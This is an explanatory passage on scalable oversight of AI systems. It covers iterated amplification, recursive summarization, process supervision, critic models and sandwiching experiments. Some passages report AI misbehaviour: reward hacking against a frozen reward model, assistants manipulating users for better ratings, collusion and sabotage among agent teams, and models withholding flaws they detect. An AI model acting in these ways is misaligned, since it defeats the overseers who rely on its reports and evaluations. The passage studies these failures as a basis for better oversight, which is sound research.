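Christiano and colleagues replaced the human H with a short program, written for each problem, that split questions correctly. They called this program the decomposition oracle. The last column gives the number of calls to the oracle from which H′ learned to imitate it.

| Problem | What X has to answer | How the oracle splits it | Oracle calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 rounds of rearrangement? | Halve the number of rounds | 7,000 |
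| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable that depends on earlier variables? | Work out the two earlier variables first | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all entries that match a pattern such as `0**1**` add up to? | Put 0, then 1, in place of the first star and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | What is the label of the group that a given point belongs to? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
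| Shortest path | How many steps lie between two points in a network? | Find the first step, then ask how far it is from there | 24,000 |

Shortest path is the least tidy of the five tasks, and so the most like a real one. The oracle compares X's suggestion for a first step with an alternative, which is either a second suggestion from X or a random neighboring point. If both steps are possible, the oracle uses X to estimate which one is closer to the destination and keeps that one. X's choices of direction and estimates of distance both start as guesses, and each improves with the help of the other.

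The team compared X with a model that learned the same problems from correct answers. X did about as well and at worst took modestly longer to learn. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that the goal was only to match ordinary training while using less information. X learned almost entirely from answers that earlier versions of itself had helped to produce, so its mistakes could have fed back into its training until the answers were badly wrong.

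Mistakes accumulated a little. X was always somewhat less accurate than the arrangement it imitated, and that arrangement was somewhat less accurate on each harder class of questions because each of its answers depended on several correct answers from X. If X gets 99% of six-round questions right and its errors are independent, H′ will get only about 98% of 13-round questions right. In these problems, the losses were small enough that X still mastered the hardest questions.

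Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, roughly a thousand times the number of oracle calls. Getting that many from a human expert would have been prohibitively expensive. However, an oracle call is a different kind of example, because it shows how to split a question. X also still trained on millions of answers, which H′ and X generated.

To produce a training answer, the software ran X and H′ between three and ten times each. X then trained on each answer about ten times, so producing an answer took about as much computation as learning from it. The method therefore used about twice as much computation per question as training alone. A second machine produced the answers while X trained, which kept the total time the same.

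Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that, because a program split the questions, their experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real questions, or whether a model could learn the messy way people would do it. They expected that imitating a real person might take a high-quality language model. Developers now have such models, so that obstacle is mostly gone, but it is still unclear whether people can split such questions well enough for the method to work.

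The toy problems also avoided a difficulty with choosing the training questions. X has to practice every kind of subquestion that H might ask. If the training set contained only questions about 13 rounds, X would never learn the answer for six. The researchers knew which subquestions would come up and made sure all of them were common in the training set, but the designer of a system for evaluating transit plans would have to guess which ones to include. Evans and colleagues noted another simplification: the 2018 team trained a new model for each problem, and each problem broke down into smaller versions of itself. A question about a tram line instead breaks down into questions about different subjects, such as geology, wages and commuting habits.

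In mid-2019 this was still the only published implementation of the method, and no one had published a version for questions in ordinary language.

### Why should several copies beat one?

The procedure depends on the assumption that a person can coordinate several copies of X so that together they do better than a single copy. If the person can't, $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ is no better than X, and X has nothing to learn from it.

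In its announcement, OpenAI split the assumption into two parts. The first is that people can do very small pieces of a task, such as judging whether one line in a computer's log looks suspicious. The second is that they can break a larger piece into smaller ones. OpenAI's example is defending a computer network, which it breaks into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The third piece is the hard one because it requires understanding both kinds of attack, so it may be no smaller than the original task.

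Human organizations often achieve far more than individuals, and Christiano and colleagues gave three reasons why coordinating copies of a model should be easier than managing people. The first is that efficiency doesn't matter. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, that would be a terrible use of ten employees, but the model can still learn from the result. The second is that the copies can work one after another. Many tasks are hard to do in parallel, and passing a project through a hundred steps in sequence is slow and expensive with people but not with a fast model. The third is that developers train every copy only to solve its assigned problem, so the human coordinating them doesn't have to deal with office politics or conflicting interests.

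The point about efficiency is the strongest, and it means that the slowness of Ought's experiments is not in itself an objection. The paper's argument for it is that a final copy of X that answers the original question after reading all the subanswers should do better than a copy that hasn't seen them. This holds when the subanswers are good, but bad ones can mislead. In Ought's film experiment, judges who read selected evidence often accepted false claims or rejected true ones.

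The point about politics is weaker than it looks, because training a model only to answer the question it receives doesn't guarantee that the model has no other aims. Iterated amplification was meant to help developers train systems that have the aims they intended, so a case for it can't rest on the assumption that training already does this.

### How far small gains can go

Even if coordination always helps a little, repeated rounds may not add up to much, because distillation loses some ability each time. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), an explainer that Christiano partly reviewed, says a round is worthwhile only if amplification adds more ability than distillation takes away. Anthony and colleagues had described the same two quantities for expert iteration. The expert's lead over the apprentice limits how much the next apprentice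 can gain, and the quality of the imitation determines how much of that potential gain is achieved.

Suppose, for illustration, that ability is a single number and that the group's ability is 10% higher than the individual's, the paper's own figure. If a newly trained X retains 95% of the group's ability, each round multiplies X's ability by 1.10 × 0.95, or 1.045, and ten rounds raise it by about 55%. If it retains only 90%, each round multiplies its ability by 0.99, and X slowly gets worse even though the group beats the individual every time. So "helps at all" is enough only if the imitation is nearly perfect, and there is less room for error when the group helps less.

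The gains can also shrink with each round. If the first round improves X by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, X never becomes more than about 21% better than it was at the start, even if distillation loses nothing. For X to answer the hardest questions, H has to keep finding useful ways to split them as X improves. HCH rests on the same premise, that at least some people could solve any problem with enough time and help. Cotra lists it as a condition of the method, and Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that the method would fall short if hard problems require flashes of insight that no tree of people can reproduce.

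The toy problems could not run into such a ceiling, because the oracle's rules for splitting a question worked at every size. Later research on language models offers some evidence about both parts of the argument. In *Test-time Recursive Thinking*, Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models make many attempts at a problem, keep notes on what they learned and choose among the attempts without outside feedback. This raised the scores of commercial models by 10.4 to 14.8 percentage points on the hardest problems in a programming benchmark. That gain is well above "helps at all", but a model coordinated the process, and the researchers did not train the models on the results.

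Repeating the gain looks harder. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model trained for several rounds on its own answers to small programming puzzles, after an exact checker had removed the wrong ones. The model improved from round to round, but the improvement never sped up. In every run, the original model overtook the trained one when both had enough attempts at each puzzle. Training had mostly made the model quicker to find answers it could already reach.

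The model in that study had a perfect checker, which iterated amplification does without. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that self-improvement works best where answers are easy to check, as in code and mathematics. But the model had no human (H) to show it how to break a puzzle into easier ones, which is where new ability is supposed to come from in iterated amplification.

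## Dividing tasks among language models

The toy problems of 2018 had known answers and simple rules for splitting them into parts. Three years later, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried the idea on novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), they trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole books. Judging a summary of a novel requires having read the novel, which takes many hours. The team estimated that each judgment would cost more than 50 times as much if its labelers (the people who supply judgments for training) had to read the book first.

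### Summaries of summaries

A simple program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage, then summarized the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages at the bottom level and 20 summaries at the next, usually with two more levels above. The model also received earlier summaries from the same level as context.

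Wu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate summaries the labelers wrote, then applied ordinary RLHF. At every level, a labeler judged a summary only against the text the model had just read, which was a passage of the novel at the bottom level and a string of the model's earlier summaries higher up. No one had to read the whole book as a result, but a labeler who approved a faithful summary of a false summary had done the job correctly. The researchers would have liked labelers to consult the original text, but their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and checking the book would have made the labelers' task harder.

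The final test used 40 popular books from 2020, too recent to be in the training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, ratings that some human summaries also received. The human summaries were still much better on average.

Summaries of whole books scored lower than the summaries from any single step, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary. Training on the upper levels didn't help. A model trained only to summarize the opening passages of books and combine those summaries into one did about as well as models trained on the whole tree. That is discouraging for amplification, in which combining the pieces is supposed to make a group better than its members.

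Many of the summaries read like lists of events. Some were wrong because the model misread a passage out of context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for another's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance. The model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried that summaries would miss details that matter only in hindsight, as in a mystery, and love or resentment that builds through hints too small for any chapter summary to mention. Ought's judges had missed scattered clues in film reviews for the same reason.

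Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they don't need the tree to summarize it. The tree still helps labelers who haven't read the book check the summary, because they can trace a suspicious claim down, level by level, to the passage it came from.

### Judging each step

Language models often do better on hard questions when they write out their reasoning before answering, a practice known as chain of thought. The reasoning is already divided into steps, so a judge can examine them one at a time. Training on these judgments is called process supervision, while training on judgments of only the final answer is called outcome supervision.

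*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school arithmetic problems. One model learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people, while the other learned only from whether its final answers were right. For each problem, the researchers drew 96 attempts and picked an answer either by majority vote or with the help of a reward model trained to predict which attempts were correct. People then checked the steps in solutions that had reached the right answer.

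| Training, and how the team picked an answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions, reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers only, reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two kinds of training led to nearly the same accuracy on final answers, and outcome supervision needed far less human writing, but the models differed in how often they made faulty steps. In one problem, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day. The outcome-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12. The figures for faulty steps are rough, since they come from 200 solutions per model and the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both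 annotators had to see an error, and 31.7% if one was enough.

A reward model trained only on final answers agreed with people's judgments of individual steps more often (85%) than with the labels it was trained on (77%). The researchers suspected that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warned against expecting the same result elsewhere, because a bad step in arithmetic usually leads to a bad answer, whereas a system that manipulates its users may get better ratings for doing so.

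The following year OpenAI found a clear advantage for process supervision. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used MATH, a much harder set of problems, and collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Their reward model estimated the probability $p_i$ that each step was correct and multiplied the results:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

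A solution with ten steps, each rated 95% likely to be correct, gets a score of about 60%. One with nine steps at 99% and one at 30% gets 27%, so a single doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. When this reward model chose among as many as 1,860 attempts at each problem, it picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. It beat both majority voting and an outcome-trained reward model, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. On physics, chemistry, calculus and competition exams too recent to be in the models' training data, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome-trained model.

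Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from DeepMind's result to the amount of labeling, since DeepMind had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. OpenAI repeated the comparison with small models, using its large reward model in place of human labelers so that only the type of supervision varied. Process supervision gave better results at every dataset size, but a small amount of it worked only about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which is roughly what DeepMind had found.

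That explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also tested different things. OpenAI trained only the judge, so the model that wrote the solutions had no chance to learn which bad steps the judge would accept. DeepMind did train a model against a step judge, and its final-answer error was 12.9%, about the same as the 12.7% from an outcome-trained reward model. OpenAI's labelers could also see the correct final answer, and they were checking the reasoning of a model no more capable than they were.

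### Whether the answer depends on the steps

A judge learns little from a model's reasoning if the model would have given the same answer regardless of that reasoning. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that the written steps may not reflect the network's internal computation. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) tested whether splitting a question into subquestions would make the answer depend more on the stated reasoning.

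A model can use three formats to answer whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. With ordinary chain of thought, it reasons in free text. In the second format, it writes subquestions, such as when each band formed, and answers them (1996 for The Shins, 2004 for Paramore) in one continuous text. In the third, "factored" format, each subquestion goes to a fresh copy of the model that sees only that subquestion, and a final call combines the answers. The factored format is a small version of HCH in which models fill every role.

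The researchers then planted a mistake in one of the steps, had the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. Separately, they added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions to separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
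| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

When the model used chain of thought, its answer stayed the same nine times out of ten after researchers planted a mistake in the reasoning, so a judge who found the error would have learned almost nothing about the answer. A suggestion from the user was a worse problem, because it swayed the model in every format and the researchers never saw the written reasoning mention it. The model resisted the suggestion best when separate copies answered the subquestions, because those copies could not see it.

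The factored format reduced accuracy by 4.2 points. The same model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples but answered directly, so the factored format kept only a third of the improvement from reasoning. Some of the loss came from subquestions that made no sense on their own, which the model sometimes repeated word for word. Part of the loss may be unavoidable, because wrong subanswers lead to wrong answers. The study covered only one model and four sets of multiple-choice questions, and its measures are indirect because researchers couldn't observe the model's real reasoning.

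### Models that learn their own splits

In iterated amplification, a person shows the model how to break up a problem. Reasoning models, which came into wide use with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, mostly learned without being shown. The model writes many long attempts at a problem with a known answer, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct ones more likely. The model learns to split a problem, try a simpler case or recheck a result more often if doing so helps.

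DeepMind's 2022 experiment included a small version of this method. The outcome-trained model generated 96 solutions to each problem and trained on the ones with the right answer. Its error rate fell from 41.5% to 23.5%, and the only human reasoning it was given was five worked examples in its prompt.

Developers therefore don't need people to decide how to divide problems with checkable answers. The 2018 proposal was meant for problems without such answers, and the success of reasoning models is weaker evidence about those. These models are trained with a reward for the answer, which doesn't depend on whether a reader can follow the steps. Any remaining argument for having people divide the tasks has to be that it makes the work easier to supervise.

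Uesato and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback for the rest. One of their reasons is that an assistant that deals with the same users for months, and is rewarded for their overall satisfaction, can gain by nudging them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. With process feedback, a judge scores each action on its merits without waiting for its effects, so training wouldn't reward this nudging, though the assistant might still influence its users.

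Process supervision is hard to apply because the judge has to understand each action. A company can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring power use and area. To judge each layout decision instead, it would need people with detailed knowledge of chip design, and it would lose any good decisions they didn't recognize. Uesato and colleagues concluded that process supervision can compete in general only if people's understanding improves, and named amplification and debate among the ways to improve it. Process supervision therefore can't replace those methods, because on hard tasks it needs one of them to work first.

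Developers have meanwhile looked for judges that require less human labor. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the central problem for reward models that judge individual steps is getting reliable labels without having people mark every step. One method it describes, Math-Shepherd, has a model continue from a given step several times and scores the step by the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer, so a step scores 0.75 if six of eight succeed. This takes no human labor, but it also removes the human judgment that made process supervision attractive. For example, the claim that there are two days in a day would probably score well because it leads to 12, the correct answer.

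These judges also have trouble with harder material. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step-judging reward models typically fail on mathematics harder than the two benchmarks used by DeepMind and OpenAI, and do worse than models prompted to criticize a solution step by step. That is a bad sign for a method meant to supervise work beyond its training examples. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a learned step judge gives the system in training another model to fool, a problem that checkable answers had just removed. It proposes having a program check each step against a declared format, which can be done exhaustively but covers only structure. When an AI agent acts in the world, it may be unclear whether a single action was correct until the results are in, which turns process supervision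 back into outcome supervision.

### A thousand agents on one theorem

Amplification also assumed that a coordinated group of copies can do better than one copy. In 2026, two companies each gave a single mathematical project to a large group of AI agents, which are models that use software tools and work through many steps by themselves. Both projects translated a known proof into Lean.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's model, formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. Dozens of agents did the work, with direction from a researcher. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could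 split a statement, and the others could look up which pieces were ready to work on.

Two months later Anthropic repeated the proof without the platform or the researcher. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how one lead agent divided the problem among 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first project, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

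The largest project was the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean.

No single agent could have done any of this in the same time, but speed alone is weak evidence. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours do more than three years of work in total, and one agent might also have finished in that time. Anthropic's early failures are better evidence about coordination. Many capable agents were not enough without a good way to share the work. Once somebody had built one, every agent could use it, an advantage over human organizations that Rohin Shah had predicted.

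However, the agents were given the most important splits. For the second Fermat run, Anthropic supplied 59 intermediate milestones, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first run. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the first proof had itself followed a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles's argument. Axiom's agents started from a blueprint with about a hundred milestones, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have made public in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Mathematicians had spent decades working out how to divide these problems. The projects are good evidence that models can subdivide and complete the resulting parts.

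Other experiments cast doubt on the hope in the 2018 paper that copies of a model would be free of office politics. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents. The agents worked together efficiently when they could treat one another as tools that take a clear request and return a clear result, but had trouble when they had to deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals. These results favor the strict form of HCH over the version in which workers talk to each other directly.

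### What the proof checker supplied

Lean correctly checked every piece of these teams' work, whoever had produced it and however convincing it looked. Careless agents could waste computing time but could not get a false lemma into the proof. Agents could also safely retry as often as they liked. With a human judge, each extra attempt is another chance to produce an error that the judge will accept, as happened with the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

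The checker's verdicts also remained valid when the agents put the pieces together. A Lean statement has one exact meaning, so an agent can build on a lemma without reading its proof or knowing where it came from. A reader without the context could misunderstand a sentence about asking for someone's hand. Because the checker makes practically no mistakes, errors also don't accumulate. A human judge who was right about each piece 99.99% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of judging all 29,500 theorems correctly.

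All of this depends on having an exact statement to prove. A transit plan has no such statement, because much of the work is deciding what the plan should achieve for the city.

Lean also exposes omissions. If a proof skips a case, the checker reports a goal that nobody has proved, and the work isn't finished until someone proves it. Hugh had no such warning when he forgot the people who live along the tram line. Experts had been reading the published classification for decades, yet Axiom's translation turned up 34 noteworthy places where the proof had to depart from it. The most serious was in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the team had to take a different route.

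## Recursive reward modeling and AI help for human evaluators

Most work can't be checked automatically the way a formal proof can. Someone has to read a novel to find out whether it is good, and an AI system learning to write novels would need thousands of readings. In November 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, in which AI systems trained on easier tasks do much of the evaluation work and a person makes the final judgment.

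The first agent, $A_1$, learns from human judgments through a reward model. A person then uses $A_1$ as an assistant to judge a second agent, $A_2$, on a task too hard to judge alone. The process repeats, with $A_{k-1}$ helping the person evaluate $A_k$ at each step. An assistant might summarize a large amount of data, solve a subproblem the person has split off, or interpret what is happening inside the agent being evaluated.

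Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as a kind of iterated amplification that replaces imitation with reward modeling, which brings back the risk of reward hacking.

### Judging a novel in parts

In their main example, an agent learns to write fantasy novels, and an assistant prepares material on several aspects of each book. The last column below illustrates what the person might still have to decide.

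| Aspect | What the assistant provides | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Plot | A summary of the story line | Whether the story makes sense and holds interest |
| Language | A check of spelling and grammar | Whether an odd spelling is a mistake or a character's dialect |
| Characters | A summary of how they develop | Whether the changes are believable |
| Prose | An assessment of how well it flows | Whether the style suits the story |

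Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel, because it concerns one aspect of the book and produces much less text. The assistant learns them through reward modeling too. Training it may take further levels of help, as in OpenAI's 2021 work on summarizing books, which used an early variant of the method.

If the evaluation covers only these four aspects, the easiest way to do well on all of them is to copy a good published novel and change the names. Originality isn't on the list, so the agent isn't penalized for copying. In general, training makes an omitted aspect worse whenever sacrificing it improves the others.

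Leike and colleagues reproduce a small example from Atari games, in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The predicted reward kept rising while the agent's true score collapsed.

Their remedy for omissions is to apply the method to the list itself. One agent proposes how to divide up the evaluation, and another points out what the proposal leaves out. This should work for plagiarism, because a person will see that it matters as soon as it is mentioned. It works less well when the person can't appreciate why an omission matters. The person also does a smaller share of the evaluation at each level, so more depends on whether the assistants' errors build up.

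### The two assumptions

The proposal rests on two stated assumptions. The first is that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough. Most people can work out what others want, and by 2018 neural networks had learned other fuzzy concepts from labeled examples, such as the difference between pictures of cats and dogs. This now looks like the safer of the two assumptions because language models usually understand ordinary requests, although a reward model still inherits the blind spots of the evaluators whose judgments it learns from.

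So a great deal depends on the second assumption, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. Leike and colleagues say this fails when the output is a bare yes or no, because judging it takes as much work as answering the question. They argue that it holds again if the user also wants an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one.

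Leike and colleagues drew theoretical support from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows modestly with the size of the problem, for instance as its square or cube. NP contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Like most computer scientists, Leike and colleagues assumed that some problems in NP are not in P.

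Their example is finding a round trip through a set of towns that visits each town exactly once, using only existing roads. Twenty towns allow about $6 \times 10^{16}$ round trips, and the worst-case running time of known algorithms grows exponentially with the number of towns. Checking a proposed trip only requires confirming that it includes every town once and that its 20 roads exist.

In the analogy, the agent proposes a piece of work $x$ and the person checks it, which corresponds to the formula $\exists x.\,\varphi(x)$: there is an $x$ that passes the check $\varphi$. Adding an assistant gives

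$$\exists x\, \forall y.\; \varphi(x, y)$$

or, there is an $x$ that passes whatever $y$ the assistant brings up. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, read the second formula as asking for an answer that has no critique a person would recognize as valid. Each further assistant adds another "there is" or "for all". Since a finite number of these is enough to write down nearly any statement that mathematicians care about, Leike and colleagues concluded that the method might cover a very wide range of tasks.

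### Does the argument apply to people?

The analogy to P and NP doesn't show that writing a novel or planning a transit system is hard to do but easy to check. If P and NP differ, some problems have that property. But a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions can be checked quickly and exactly, and whether a novel can be checked that way is the point in dispute. The analogy also treats the human evaluator as a computer that never makes mistakes. Real evaluators do make mistakes, which can lead to reward hacking.

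Asking for an explanation doesn't always resolve the yes-or-no exception either. If a round trip exists, the trip itself is an explanation that anyone can check, but if none exists, there may be no short way to show it. Similarly, a reviewer can prove that a program has a bug by giving an input on which it fails, but no single input proves that the program has no bugs.

Saunders and colleagues add that some questions may never lead to easier ones. Judging a plan to solve climate change raises complex economic questions, and answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change.

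Experiments on language models support the assumption for some tasks. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that small models learned to recognize valid round trips with at least 98% accuracy, and proves that a model can become a good checker without becoming able to find solutions efficiently. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o did equally well on 181 mathematics problems whether it solved them itself or checked a much smaller model's attempts, but checking took 193 tokens per prompt instead of 483.

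It is less clear whether answers to factual questions are easier to check than to produce. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model was no better at recognizing right answers to such questions than at producing them, but disputes that this holds for facts in general. It might, because someone who doesn't know the capital of a country gains little from seeing a proposed answer.

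### Finding flaws in summaries

The asymmetry in software suggests that an assistant can help by pointing out specific flaws that a person can confirm, without having to show that the work is good. A model that does this is called a critic.

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on summaries and critiques that people had written. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game. The researchers then gave labelers unlimited time to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of longer passages. Half the time, labelers also saw eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

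Labelers with this help found about 50% more flaws. When they judged the model's own summaries, they criticized 78%, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Misleading critiques of good summaries would also have increased the count, so the increase alone doesn't show that labelers judged better. The researchers therefore had some people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw, and later asked them whether the labelers had found it. Labelers found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The summary writers considered 71% of the critiques from assisted labelers valid, compared with 73% of those from unassisted labelers, so the extra critiques were nearly as good as the rest.

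That is good evidence that critics can help on a task that wasn't very hard. People could judge a summary without help in about ten minutes, and even with help they missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The critic also learned only by imitating human critiques, so its training didn't reward it for making false ones sound convincing.

### Flaws a model recognizes but does not state

A model's critiques can't help a human evaluator with flaws that the model detects but doesn't mention. Saunders and colleagues looked for such flaws by having a model write two answers to the same question and choosing between them in two ways. In the first, they took the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, a person judged how serious the criticisms were, and the researchers took the answer whose criticisms were less serious. If the first method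 picks better answers, the model can detect flaws that it doesn't mention in its critiques.

The ratings did better than the critiques on summaries, by about as much in bigger models as in smaller ones. The critiques did better on addition problems and reading-comprehension questions, so the gap depends on the task.

For summaries, the model might have recognized a careless labeler's writing style and predicted that the answer was flawed without being able to identify the flaw. In that case, it would have had no specific flaw to report. Bigger models also wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticize. Still, recursive reward modeling needs assistants to share the information they have, and training them to write critiques didn't ensure that they did.

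### Working with an unreliable assistant

In the same year, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* reported the first sandwiching study. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Others came from QuALITY and were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult.

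| Who answered | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with its best reasoning method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined by vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants worked out ways to question the model. They asked it for separate facts before asking for an answer, so that its opinion wouldn't influence them too early. Some asked it whether each choice was true or false, restarting the conversation each time to see whether it would contradict itself.

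The study's final results included only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each task for outscoring the model without help, with 84% on one task and 89% on the other. This fits the logic of sandwiching, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible for anyone supervising a superhuman system. When their combined vote on an exam question had 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time.

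*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the data and proposed a simpler explanation for the success. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. On the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right, which counts against the idea that careful questioning exposed its errors.

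By a rough calculation, the simple rule could explain all of the improvement on the exam but not all of it on the stories. If people knew 43% of the exam answers and guessed among four choices on the rest, they would score 57% alone, as they did. If they instead took the model's direct answer whenever they didn't know, and it was right 57% of the time on those questions too, they would score about 76%, close to the actual 75%. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, below the actual 77%, so people probably contributed something more, such as checking the model's quotations against the text.

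The rule works because people and the model know different things. Once a model knows everything its judge knows, the judge can only defer to it.

### Real bugs and invented ones

OpenAI next tried critics on part of the work that goes into training ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files in `/safedir`, so it checked that the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT wrote that a user could get around this check by giving another folder a name that started with "safedir".

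To train CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and wrote down what they had done. They also tried to make sure that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained the model on those rankings by ordinary RLHF. Because the contractors knew which bug was there, an impressive but irrelevant critique was less likely to fool them. This was a sensible way to get reliable judgments, but it depends on people being able to make the errors themselves.

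Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% on code with inserted bugs. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, so haste was not the main reason their critiques were preferred less often.

CriticGPT also described bugs that didn't exist, and did so much more often than people. A critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs and invents more false ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating up to 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

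$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticized}$$

A larger $\lambda$ favors longer lists. They didn't know which setting would be best for training, where missing a bug can lead to bad work being rewarded and inventing one can lead to good work being penalized.

People who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs, since people mainly helped by deleting false claims.

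McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique gave the answer a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without a critique did so only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since the first covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and the critique may have swayed some reviewers. Even so, the critic found errors in real training data that people had missed.

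The team did not train a model on the assisted judgments to see whether it wrote better code. They called critique only the first step of recursive reward modeling and said they didn't know whether it could support the later steps. They also hadn't tested errors spread over many lines, which may be especially hard to describe. Recchia and colleagues cite evidence against the basic premise from Sinha and colleagues, who found in 2025 that language models often failed to show what was wrong with a subtly faulty program even when they could write a correct one from scratch.

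### More research, more confidence

Bowman's participants could consult only the model. In the larger of two experiments, Recchia and colleagues tested whether people would do better with time and internet access. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants first gave their own estimate, then saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then did about 20 minutes of online research without using AI. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

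Half of the participants also received GPT-4's list of questions to research when checking its answer. They got 73% of the answers right, and the others got 74%. Both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave.

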